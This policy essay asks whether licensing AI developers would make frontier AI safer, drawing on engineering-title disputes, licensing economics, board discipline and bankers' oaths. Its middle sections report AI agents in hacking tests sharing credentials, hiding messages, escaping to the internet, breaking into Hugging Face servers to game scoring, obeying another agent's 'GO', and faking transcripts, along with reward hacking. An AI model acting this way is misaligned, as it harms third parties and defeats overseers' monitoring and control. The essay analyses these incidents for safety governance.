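The government sided with the companies and on November 6, 2023 announced a bill to let anyone use the title. Three days later the court also ruled for the companies, finding that the employees in question were not practicing engineering. The law took effect on December 7. The Court of Appeal later dismissed APEGA's appeal as moot. According to APEGA (2024), the appeal court also held that some of the first judge's broader comments set no precedent, so "software engineer" was the only title opened to everyone.

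Anyone who practices engineering in Alberta's technology industry still needs a license, as APEGA's chief executive, Nagendran (2023), pointed out in *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*. The companies had won the right to use a job title, but programmers whose work counted as engineering still had to be licensed.

The dispute then spread to Ontario, where a Toronto company, Secoda, said in April 2024 that the province's regulator had given it 15 days to remove the title from its website. Ontario's government said it was not considering changing the law. British Columbia amended its law in May 2025 so that ministers could lift the restriction on the title by regulation. They had not done so by the time of the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), but the report leaves open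 the possibility that they will.

British Columbia is a more useful comparison for AI than Texas because it reserves the work as well as the title for registrants, and does so without relying on sealed drawings. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Software Engineering Applicants* counts software as engineering if developing it required a systematic, disciplined and quantifiable approach, and if one could reasonably expect its failure to harm life, health, property, economic interests, public welfare or the environment. Read literally, this covers a great deal of commercial software. Yet the regulator lists only a little over 700 people working in software engineering, including trainees, and had about 45,000 registrants of all kinds in 2025. Perhaps few programmers meet the test, or many meet it but have never registered. The figures don't show which, but they suggest that reserving work by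 statute achieves little if nobody can easily tell who is doing it.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, concludes that the software license "paints a bleak picture" for licensing AI developers. Hadley lists the exemptions, weak enforcement and lack of interest outside Texas among the likely causes of its failure. The first two are features of a particular law. They probably also explain much of the third, because few people will study thermodynamics to get a license for work they already do legally.

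The software episode is strong evidence against an optional license or certificate for AI. Most members of the British Computer Society say they want one, but answering a survey doesn't commit them to getting it. If legislators simply added AI to the existing engineering laws, an exemption like the one in Texas would mean that hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic needed a license, because frontier developers build their own models with their own employees.

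Neither country has tried a compulsory license for a small and dangerous part of the software industry. Suppose a law made it an offense to begin a training run above a certain size without a license holder's approval. Every frontier developer would need license holders, however unpopular the exam was, and the regulator would have only a few companies to watch. The low turnout in the United States provides almost no evidence about how such a law would work.

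A small profession could have trouble supporting a regulator. In November 2025 British Columbia's government decided against regulating home inspectors as a profession, partly because there were too few of them to pay for and staff a regulatory body. A board for frontier AI developers might have the same problem if it depended on individual fees. Their employers could easily afford to fund it, but that would give the companies more influence over the board.

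A compulsory license would also need to survive lobbying. American states seldom repeal licensing laws, but a government can keep a license and loosen the rules around it, as Texas and Alberta both did. Nagendran attributed the change in Alberta to pressure from the technology industry, which was fighting only over a job title. AI companies would have far more reason to fight a rule that could stop a training run.

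## Would licensing make developers' work safer?

A license would probably make developers more consistent about precautions they already understand, such as isolating an AI model while they test it for dangerous abilities. It would do much less about problems that nobody knows how to solve, because examiners would not know the correct answers either. Most research on licensing is about whether customers get better service, and the strongest evidence that licensing saves lives comes from the licensing of American midwives a century ago.

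### The economic case for a minimum standard

Economists usually justify licensing by pointing to customers who cannot judge what they are buying. Hayne Leland modeled this mathematically in 1979. In his model, customers cannot tell good providers from bad ones, so every provider has to charge the same price, which reflects average quality. The best providers then leave for occupations where they can earn more.

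Suppose three electricians do work worth $20, $100 and $150 to a customer, and could earn $10, $50 and $95 in other jobs. If all three work, customers will pay the average, $90. The best electrician can earn $95 elsewhere and leaves, so the price falls to $60. Now suppose the law bars the worst electrician. Customers can then expect work worth at least $100, so the best electrician comes back and the price settles at $125.

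The blog Healthcare Economist models the general case. Quality, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *R(q)*, which rises with quality, is what a person of that quality could earn elsewhere. If everyone up to quality *q\** stays in the occupation, their average quality is *q\**/2. The price, *p*, depends on average quality and the number of providers, so the market settles where *p(q\*/2, q\*) = R(q\*)*. With a minimum standard *L*, the condition becomes *p((q\* + L)/2, q\* − L) = R(q\*)*. Average quality is now higher and there are fewer providers, and both changes raise the price, which draws in higher-quality providers.

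Leland showed that when customers cannot observe quality, a low minimum standard always leaves society better off than no standard, but a high one may not, because it excludes people whose work was worth having. A standard helps most when customers care a lot about quality and would buy almost as much at a higher price, and when better quality is cheap to provide. In a later working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger found that even a low standard may not leave society better off if the most able people give up the least by staying in the occupation.

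Leland expected a profession that set its own standard to set it too high. According to Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, he preferred certification to licensing because customers could still choose a cheaper service. Jonathan Berk, a finance professor, is more skeptical of licensing. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), he argues that prices already fall when customers know that a market contains charlatans. Driving the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices, which leaves customers worse off in Berk's model.

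This argument fits AI developers poorly in any case, because AI companies hire them. A frontier company can test an engineer at an interview, read their code and watch them work for years. Svorny discusses research on hospitals, which can check a nurse's skills cheaply and so gain little directly from nurse licensing. Sharma points out that the public is much worse at judging a finished model. But the public would learn little from an engineer's license about a product that hundreds of people had worked on.

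### When the developer and the buyer both accept the danger

Better information for customers would do little to protect the victims of a catastrophe, most of whom would not be customers. A drug company might pay for a model that speeds up its research even if it and the developer both know that the model could help someone else make a biological weapon. If the deal is profitable and most of the harm would fall on other people, both have a reason to go ahead. The OpenAI tests that led to the break-in on Hugging Face's servers, for example, harmed a company that had no part in them.

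Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. Svorny says externalities provide one of the few arguments for licenses over certificates, and gives infectious disease as an example. A patient who chooses cheap, incompetent treatment may infect other people, so the law might let only trained people provide treatment. A certificate would not solve this problem because the patient could still go to someone without one. Similarly, an AI company that stood to gain from a risky training run could hire uncertified engineers for it.

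The same example shows how a license could backfire. If licensing makes doctors expensive, more people will treat themselves, and Svorny notes that disease might then spread further than before. Similarly, risky AI work could move to people the license does not cover.

Because of the externality, a license also has to do more than keep out people who do bad work, which is enough in Leland's market. An excellent AI engineer may understand how dangerous a model is and release it anyway, and an exam would not identify that person. Svorny likewise argues that no medical licensing exam can screen out applicants who might later cheat their patients. A license could restrain such people only through the threat of punishment.

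### What licensing did for quality in other occupations

The evidence from midwifery is the most favorable to licensing. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares American states and cities that had a midwifery law with those that did not yet have one, as the laws were introduced at different times between 1900 and 1940. Requiring midwives to hold a license reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, and may have slightly reduced infant deaths. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

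The study measured deaths, which makes it more relevant to catastrophic risk than research based on customer ratings. But midwives had proven methods to learn, such as keeping their hands and instruments clean, and AI developers have fewer of these. A midwife's mistake also usually harmed one mother or baby, so deaths would fall roughly in proportion to mistakes. In AI development, a single mistake could account for nearly all the harm the profession ever does.

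Studies of modern occupations are less encouraging. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a large website where Americans hire people for home repairs and improvements. Customers paid much more attention to prices and reviews than to whether the website had verified a worker's license. In states with stricter licensing rules, workers faced less competition and charged higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. These results measure satisfaction, which may not reflect safety, because a homeowner can rate a new bathroom the day it is finished but may not discover dangerous wiring for years.

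In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Bradley Larsen and colleagues studied American schoolteachers from 1991 to 2007. They measured teachers' quality by the selectivity of the colleges they had attended, which reflects who enters the job, not how much pupils learn. Among secondary school teachers, stricter licensing requirements raised quality at the bottom of the range. That is where a minimum standard should help, and where we would want it to help if the worst practitioners cause the disasters. But frontier AI developers already choose their researchers from many very able applicants, so an exam that most competent engineers could pass would exclude few of the people they hire.

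Svorny complained in 1997 that no study had tried to calculate the net gain from licensing. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas have since done so in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimate that licensing reduces the total value workers and customers get from these occupations by an average of 12%. Customers seemed to value the licensed service more, which offset about 80% of the increase in price. However, Kleiner and Soltas infer quality from what customers are willing to pay. Customers pay for benefits to themselves, so a license that protected strangers could look like a waste of money on this measure.

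None of these studies measured rare disasters, and average quality can improve a lot without much effect on the chance of one. Suppose four careful AI companies each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a reckless fifth company has an 8% chance. If licensing halves the risk at the four careful companies and changes nothing at the fifth, the combined risk falls only from about 10% to about 9%.

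One experiment directly tested whether written standards influence people who make software. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes how McNamara and colleagues studied 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They found no evidence that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics affected how participants resolved work-related ethical dilemmas. As Hadley notes, participants only reviewed the code before responding to 11 scenarios. A license would add years of training and the threat of losing a career, so it might have more effect. But the result does not support assuming that developers will behave differently once a board has published standards.

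### What an exam could ask in 2026

Some of the material for an exam already exists. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the fundamentals of computer security were as important as ever. The fundamentals it listed are much older than large AI models: giving each system only the access it needs, separating systems from one another, and checking identities rigorously. An examiner could also ask how to store a model's weights so that few people can copy them, or what a developer should record before a dangerous test, including who approved it and who can stop it.

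Monitoring is less settled. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other software to read this text and raise an alarm if the model seems to be planning something it should not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says such monitors would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had they been running on those tests. The estimate is for the monitors OpenAI had in late August, after it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring methods, so the July version might have done worse.

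Some models also try to falsify the record of what they did. The evaluation group METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes were small in scale, but the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to get through and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A licensing exam could reasonably require candidates to know that a dangerous test needs a monitor, but they could not learn from the exam how far to trust that monitor.

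Safety tests have a similar weakness, because a model can behave very differently depending on the software and instructions around it. When OpenAI repeated its cybersecurity test with the setup that ChatGPT customers use, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A reassuring result in one setting may therefore be weak evidence of safety in another. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned.

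Developers know least about how to train a model that has no tendency to misbehave. One persistent problem is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, used the flaw to access the original, and copied it. Training then rewarded the agent, which made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as models and tasks become more complex. It also has trouble distinguishing hacks from legitimate solutions, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what a user wants.

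An exam written in December 2026 might therefore include questions like these:

| Question | Is there an agreed answer? |
|---|---|
| Should agents in separate tests share one set of login credentials? | Yes. They should not. |
| Who should be able to copy a frontier model's weights? | Yes. As few people as possible. |
| Should a company monitor a model while testing its hacking ability? | Yes, though experts may disagree about the method. |
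| How much confidence should a developer have in a model whose monitor has raised no alarms? | No |
| How can a developer reward clever shortcuts without also rewarding cheating? | No |
| How can a developer be sure that a model will ignore bad instructions from other agents? | No |

If an AI exam had to be multiple-choice, like the engineering exam that Knight and Leveson criticized, it would consist mostly of security questions and leave out most of what makes advanced AI dangerous. A candidate could get full marks without knowing how to keep a very capable model under control, because the board's members wouldn't know how either and couldn't test for it. The public might still take the license as proof that its holder could control such a model. The ACM had a similar fear about licensing software engineers.

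### What went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, or "flag", to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they had access to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages, because some tasks required installing programs.

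The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login credentials. By May 26, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around then, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

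OpenAI had another chance to stop the agents on June 27, when a security tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept using Artifactory, so heavily that it crashed on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator access to it. The company removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7.

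The next day, the agents found a new way onto the internet and a new way to leave messages, by writing them into folder names. According to METR, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

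Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, after a separate alert.

METR investigated the agents' behavior, mostly from July 7 to July 13. It did not investigate how OpenAI's staff responded or what the company planned to change, so nearly everything public about the human decisions comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how those decisions look.

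### Which failures a competence rule might have prevented

The shared credentials are the clearest case. Anyone studying for a security exam would learn not to give the same login to agents that are supposed to be isolated. METR believes Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate, which made it a poor choice for a server that all the agents could reach. A competent reviewer might have caught this before the first test. Separate credentials would have made it harder for the agents to communicate but might not have stopped them, since they later managed to communicate with only the basic permissions they needed to install software.

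A rule could also have required OpenAI to monitor the tests. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It had good reason to switch off some of the safeguards it builds into its products, since it wanted to know what the models could do without them. But that reason didn't apply to the monitors, which can alert staff without changing what the model can do.

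The delays in May and June are harder to judge. A rule that staff must stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission would have applied in both months. Without such a rule, the people on call had to decide whether they were seeing a dangerous escape or another odd result from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to attack software. Better training might have helped them, but clear instructions and the authority to stop the test would probably have helped more.

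The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from this group. Many were probably impossible. A sensible testing standard might require that agents have a way to report that they are stuck and stop. It could not simply ban impossible tasks, because a test of a model's limits has to include very hard ones, and METR notes that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable.

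OpenAI could not have learned from any competence rule how to train models that did not behave this way. It believes the agents learned to communicate secretly because it had trained models to work in authorized teams, and they extended the habit to situations where it had forbidden contact. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. OpenAI is now building training exercises to make its models distrust such messages, but it does not yet know how well the exercises will work.

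An exam also could not have listed the previously unknown software flaws that the agents found, but it could have taught developers to assume that such flaws exist and to use several independent barriers, so that breaking one does not expose everything behind it. OpenAI drew the same lesson after the incident.

OpenAI's staff probably knew enough to do better. One of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a conference talk on building secure environments for AI agents. He warned that a model might try to take over the system it was running on in an "overzealous" attempt to help. The Stack, which reported the talk, concluded that OpenAI had strengthened the sandbox while paying too little attention to a weak point in the barrier around it. Bhardwaj would presumably have passed an exam on the subject. OpenAI failed to apply this knowledge to every test, and an entry exam does little to fix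 that. A binding standard might do more, as long as it covered internal research, which Sharma's proposed license would exempt.

### Starting with crude rules

The law professor Bryan Choi has questioned whether courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is new and its members disagree on how to do the work. Sharma replies that "those are the very reasons for professionalization", since engineers already have knowledge and good intentions, and a profession would push them to turn these into shared rules, however crude at first.

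OpenAI's response to the break-in is some evidence for this view. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, can use tools during training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. None of these measures requires solving reward hacking. A licensing board could adopt similar rules for the whole industry and discipline developers who ignored them.

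Other companies need such rules too. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So far each company decides for itself what to change. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say the industry has not yet settled which standards and controls it should adopt.

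A board would have to work quickly to be useful. OpenAI announced its new rules about five weeks after it discovered what its agents had done, whereas the engineering exam that Knight and Leveson described took years to update. The most important requirements would therefore have to go into rules of conduct, which a board can amend between exams. Even then, the rules would mostly guard against accidents like past ones, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

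Medicine improved its rules over many generations of patients, and doctors learned most from failures small enough for the profession to survive and study. AI developers can also learn from near misses, and OpenAI's agents had several between May and July. A licensing board could have learned from these only if someone at the company had recognized their significance and reported them.

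## Would licensed developers refuse unsafe work?

Developers who know that a test or training run is unsafe may still go along with it, because their employer can offer them a bonus, fire them, or give the work to somebody else. A license could change their decision if they feared losing it, or if they expected every other license holder to refuse the same order, so that the employer could not replace them. Fear of losing a license would probably get most developers to follow safety rules that an inspector can check, if the board enforced them. Collective refusal is harder to count on, unless a project needs skills that very few people have.

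### The license as a bond

Economists sometimes describe a license as a bond, something valuable that a person forfeits by breaking a promise. The reasoning comes from research on corruption by Becker and Stigler (1974), who asked in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* what a government must pay its officials to stop them from taking bribes. Officials who earn more than they could elsewhere have something to lose if the government catches them. High wages are expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging officials a fee when they start the job.

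Svorny applies the idea to doctors. Licensing keeps competitors out and raises doctors' earnings, so a doctor who loses the license loses those earnings and the return on years of training. Low-paid training works like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, because people accept it for higher pay later. A certificate would be a weaker bond, since uncertified competitors would hold earnings down. Fines can also be weak, because offenders can escape them by moving their assets or declaring bankruptcy.

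Suppose an AI developer earns $1 million a year at a frontier company and could earn $300,000 in a job that needs no license. Losing the license ten years before retirement would cost $7 million, ignoring interest. Now suppose the developer could gain $500,000 by breaking a safety rule, perhaps through a bonus for finishing a model on time. If *p* is the chance of losing the license, the developer loses out on average when

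*p* × $7,000,000 > $500,000,

so the bond deters the breach if *p* is more than about 7%.

A license could work as a bond without raising pay, because AI companies already pay high salaries and a board could take that pay away by revoking the license. Today, a developer fired by one company can go to a competitor, but a developer who lost their license could not do the licensed work at any company.

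Some developers would gain more from an unsafe launch than they would lose with their license. If a launch would add $10 million to the value of a developer's shares, even certain punishment would not deter them. Developers also have less to lose if they do not expect long careers, and the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer who expected only two more years of high pay would lose $1.4 million along with the license, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 36% to deter them.

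According to Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, a bond that workers forfeit if caught cheating must be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. In theory, an employer could demand a huge bond and rarely check on anyone, but employers seldom ask for bonds, and many inspect every expense claim. Dickens and colleagues think the likeliest reasons are that the law limits the penalties employers can write into contracts, and that harsh punishments hurt morale. A licensing board's penalties would also be limited, because it could not take away more than a career is worth. To deter developers further, it would have to catch more of them, which means paying for inspectors.

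### Why a board cannot wait for the disaster

Suppose skipping a safety test creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million, which is more than the developer's whole bond. Even a board that caught every offender could not make the developer bear that full loss, so a developer who stood to gain $8 million would still skip the test.

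A board that acted only after a disaster would deter almost nothing. A developer who could gain $500,000 by taking a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $7 million would face an expected loss of only $70. The board also might not survive the worst disasters to discipline anyone.

The board would therefore have to punish the skipped test, whether or not harm followed. If it inspected one dangerous test in ten and always noticed a missing precaution, the developer would face an expected loss of $700,000, enough to outweigh the bonus. This works for rules that an inspector can check against a company's records, such as whether a monitor was running, whether the agents shared login credentials, and whether anyone stopped the test when the alarm went off. It works badly for questions of judgment, such as whether a model is trustworthy enough to use inside the company, because an inspector who disagreed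 with the developer's answer would struggle to prove misconduct.

The board would also need smaller penalties for smaller breaches. Dickens and colleagues mention an old objection to harsh punishment, that a thief who faces execution for stealing $10 might as well steal $10,000. Similarly, developers who would lose their careers over an incomplete log might hide it, along with everything else that went wrong that day.

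### How boards treat their own members

The bond is worth little if boards rarely punish anyone, and Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Allensworth has found that they are often very lenient. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she spent four years attending board meetings in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people from 28 professions. The first meeting concerned a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. She told Freakonomics Radio that he got his license back, and that the board spent most of the hearing on how to make him work with a chaperone without alerting his patients.

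Tennessee's medical board put another doctor on probation after a search of his house turned up drugs he was not supposed to have. While on probation, he began dealing Suboxone, an addiction treatment that people also abuse, and the board gave him another chance. During the pandemic, he charged $50 for notes stating that people who had tested positive for COVID did not have it. The board revoked his license only after a federal court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and still left him a way to get it back.

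Boards were also slow to act when others had already done the investigating. After the federal government arrested about 30 Tennessee health professionals for dealing opioids, Allensworth watched the boards hold meeting after meeting without acting against most of them. The boards could have used an emergency procedure to suspend their licenses. Officials told her they were waiting for the criminal cases to finish, which took a year or two.

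Allensworth attributes this to how boards are staffed, funded and alerted to misconduct, not to corruption. Most board members are doctors, and they tend to see an accused doctor as someone like themselves who lost their way. License fees pay for the investigators, and the doctors on the board want to keep those fees low. Boards also depend on complaints from customers, who sometimes want the misconduct, as people buying opioids do. This last problem would be worse for an AI board, because a company that ordered a reckless training run would not complain about the engineers who carried it out.

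These observations come from one state and do not show how often boards fail. Svorny found in 1987 that state medical boards disciplined doctors about as often as courts punished members of the public for crimes. But we can learn little from that rate about what the doctors were punished for. Svorny also describes a study of the Antwerp Bar in the 1980s, which found that the bar mostly punished lawyers for things like drunk driving and unpaid debts, or for improper behavior toward the bar itself.

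If an AI board discovered 20% of serious breaches and revoked the license in one proven case out of ten, a developer who committed a serious breach would face a 2% chance of losing their license, well below the 7% in the example. Allensworth still thinks licensing makes sense for dangerous jobs that require professional judgment. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, her remedies include giving boards more money, more outside members and stricter procedures, and states might have to abolish the boards and make the decisions themselves. AI licensing would probably need to start out that way, because the field is small enough that many engineers on a board would know the people they were judging.

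### Lawsuits and the Hyatt Regency collapse

Sharma would back up the threat of discipline with malpractice suits, but a court cannot collect more than a person and their insurer can pay. An engineer with $5 million in savings and $10 million in insurance could pay at most $15 million toward a $1 trillion disaster. Lawsuits would be more useful after something like the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim and costs that a court could add up. Insurers could also require precautions, such as a monitor on every dangerous test.

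Judging by medicine, suing the employer may help more. Svorny reports that American courts shifted liability for doctors' misconduct to hospitals and health maintenance organizations. Partly as a result, these institutions began to review their doctors seriously, which Svorny thinks considerably weakened the case for licensing. AI companies have more money than their engineers and more control over how testing is done, so company liability would probably have a larger effect in AI too.

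The Hyatt Regency collapse, which Sharma cites as a lesson in responsibility, shows how a license can fail to deter unsafe work. The original design hung two walkways from the same long rods, but the engineers approved a change that hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. They had licenses to lose, but they never did the calculation that would have revealed the danger, so they saw no reason to refuse. Missouri revoked two of their licenses more than four years after the collapse.

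The rule that whoever seals a design is responsible for all of it may still have made later engineers more careful. It gives one person a strong reason to check everyone else's work, although nobody can yet check a large AI model as thoroughly as a steel rod.

### Leaving the employer without a replacement

Developers who do see the danger may still fear losing their jobs if they object. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) write in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that developers often asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over work they considered unethical. In a typical case, a developer finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing this would make the tool perform worse, and when the developer complains, the managers are indifferent or threaten to bring in somebody else.

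Strümke and colleagues call the choice to refuse unsafe work a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused, but they don't because each has too much to lose. In their model, the company wants profit and the public wants ethical AI. The developer also wants ethical AI, but cares more about keeping the job. Someone who refuses alone loses the job and achieves nothing, because the company hires a replacement who does the work.

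Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory license and a binding code of ethics for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. An employer would then have little reason to fire a developer who refused unsafe work, because any replacement would have to follow the same code or risk losing their license. Strümke and colleagues argue that this would also help companies that want to behave well but fear losing business to less careful competitors, since those competitors couldn't find willing developers either.

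Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to refuse the same uses, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's refusal had created an opening for its competitors. A professional code that prohibited such work would have applied to engineers at all three companies.

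Strümke and colleagues have no data on how often licensed professionals refuse orders. They acknowledge that medicine's system isn't foolproof and that professional codes might achieve less than they expect. Their argument also depends on nearly everyone obeying the code, which is a demanding condition because a company needs only a small team to do unsafe work.

### How many people would have to refuse?

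Suppose 2,000 licensed people have the skills for a dangerous project, and the project needs 50 of them. If 1,950 refuse, the company can still hire the other 50, so more than 97.5% have to refuse to stop the project. The share who must refuse falls quickly if fewer people are qualified.

| Qualified license holders | Share who must refuse to stop a project that needs 50 people | People still available if 90% refuse |
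|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | More than 97.5% | 200 |
| 500 | More than 90% | 50 |
| 100 | More than 50% | 10 |

If an unsafe project needed 50 people and 2,000 were qualified, nine out of ten could refuse and the remaining 200 would still be enough for four such projects. Some doctors still deal in opioids, even though medicine has had codes of ethics for far longer than AI has existed. If only 100 people were qualified, a bare majority could stop the project by refusing. The larger pool is more realistic for the project as a whole, because most people who can write good machine learning code could probably do parts of a frontier company's work. The smaller pool might apply to a particular step, such as keeping a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, if few people had done it before.

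A company that depended on 100 people would have a strong incentive to train more, and it could use AI to reduce the number it needed. If 10 people with AI agents could do the work of 50, more than 90 of the 100 would have to refuse to take part in order to stop the work. A licensing law would at least have to prevent the company from replacing licensed developers with AI agents, which have no license to lose.

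Refusal can still help when it doesn't stop a project. If half of an experienced team walks out, the company loses time, and its directors may ask why. But the model of Strümke and colleagues is also meant to ensure that developers don't suffer personally for refusing. It can do this only if the employer cannot find anyone else to do the job, and in a large profession the employer usually could.

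### What an oath does

Sharma hopes that developers would eventually refuse unsafe work out of loyalty to the public, with less need for threats. The Netherlands has tried to create this kind of loyalty among bankers. Since January 2015, Dutch law has required people working in the financial sector to swear or promise to act ethically and put the customer's interests at the center. Those who break the rules of conduct can face discipline.

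In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested how Dutch bankers behave when a customer's interests conflict with the bank's. They sent trained testers, posing as customers, to 201 bank branches to ask about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mention that they had €12,000 in savings. Paying from savings would leave €4,000, more than the roughly €3,800 a Dutch budgeting institute recommended keeping for emergencies in this situation, so a loan would mainly benefit the bank.

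The law had required all the advisers to take the oath, but 46% still favored the loan when the testers did not mention the oath. That fell to 30% when the testers began by asking what the oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect. The study had no group of advisers who had never taken the oath, so it measures the effect of a reminder and cannot show what the oath did by itself. Some advisers may have remembered their duty, and others may have been wary of a customer who knew about the oath.

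AI companies could easily copy the reminder, for instance by asking developers to restate their duty to the public before they start a dangerous test. But I expect the effect would be smaller, because the bankers were talking to the person their bad advice would hurt, and AI developers rarely meet the people they endanger. Mittelstadt cites research showing that professionals behave less ethically when they are far from their potential victims. The bankers also had less to lose by doing the right thing, since the Netherlands had banned commissions for financial advisers in 2013.

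Mittelstadt also describes a review of many studies, which found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes had an effect only when organizations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. A board can enforce a code from outside, but most of a developer's working culture comes from the company.

### What an employer can still do

Mittelstadt doubts that individuals can fix the problem, because companies and their employees owe their main legal duties to shareholders, and developers who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Sharma replies that licensed engineers could dissent without resigning, because a professional association would protect them.

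Sharma's reply is convincing when an order breaks a written rule. If a manager tells an engineer to run a dangerous test without a monitor, the engineer can point to the rule, and the manager knows that any other license holder would face the same penalty for running it. It is less convincing when an engineer thinks a training run is reckless but no rule forbids it. The company could then find a colleague who disagreed, and both engineers would be acting within the profession's standards. It could also divide the work so that nobody knew enough about the whole project to object.

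A law could prohibit companies from firing an engineer for refusing to break the code, as Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues suggest for their AI architects. But a company could also punish the engineer by denying them a promotion or keeping them off the best projects, and its reason would be much harder to prove.

A license could even give employers more power over their staff. Dickens and colleagues point out that workers are reluctant to trust an employer with a large bond, because the employer can threaten to take it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity would not solve this, since the employer could still use the threat to demand harder work or lower pay. If anyone could file a complaint, as under the NCEES draft, an AI company could likewise threaten to report a troublesome engineer for some minor breach from the previous year. Unless the board protected engineers against such retaliation, the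 fear of losing a license might make them more obedient.

### What AI employees have been willing to sign

Many AI developers are already worried about their work. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by early August.

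The letter is weaker evidence that developers would refuse unsafe work than it appears from the number of signers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Signing it also required little defiance, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter would not put their names to a request that two of the companies supported, so the share willing to defy a direct order is probably smaller than the share who signed by name.

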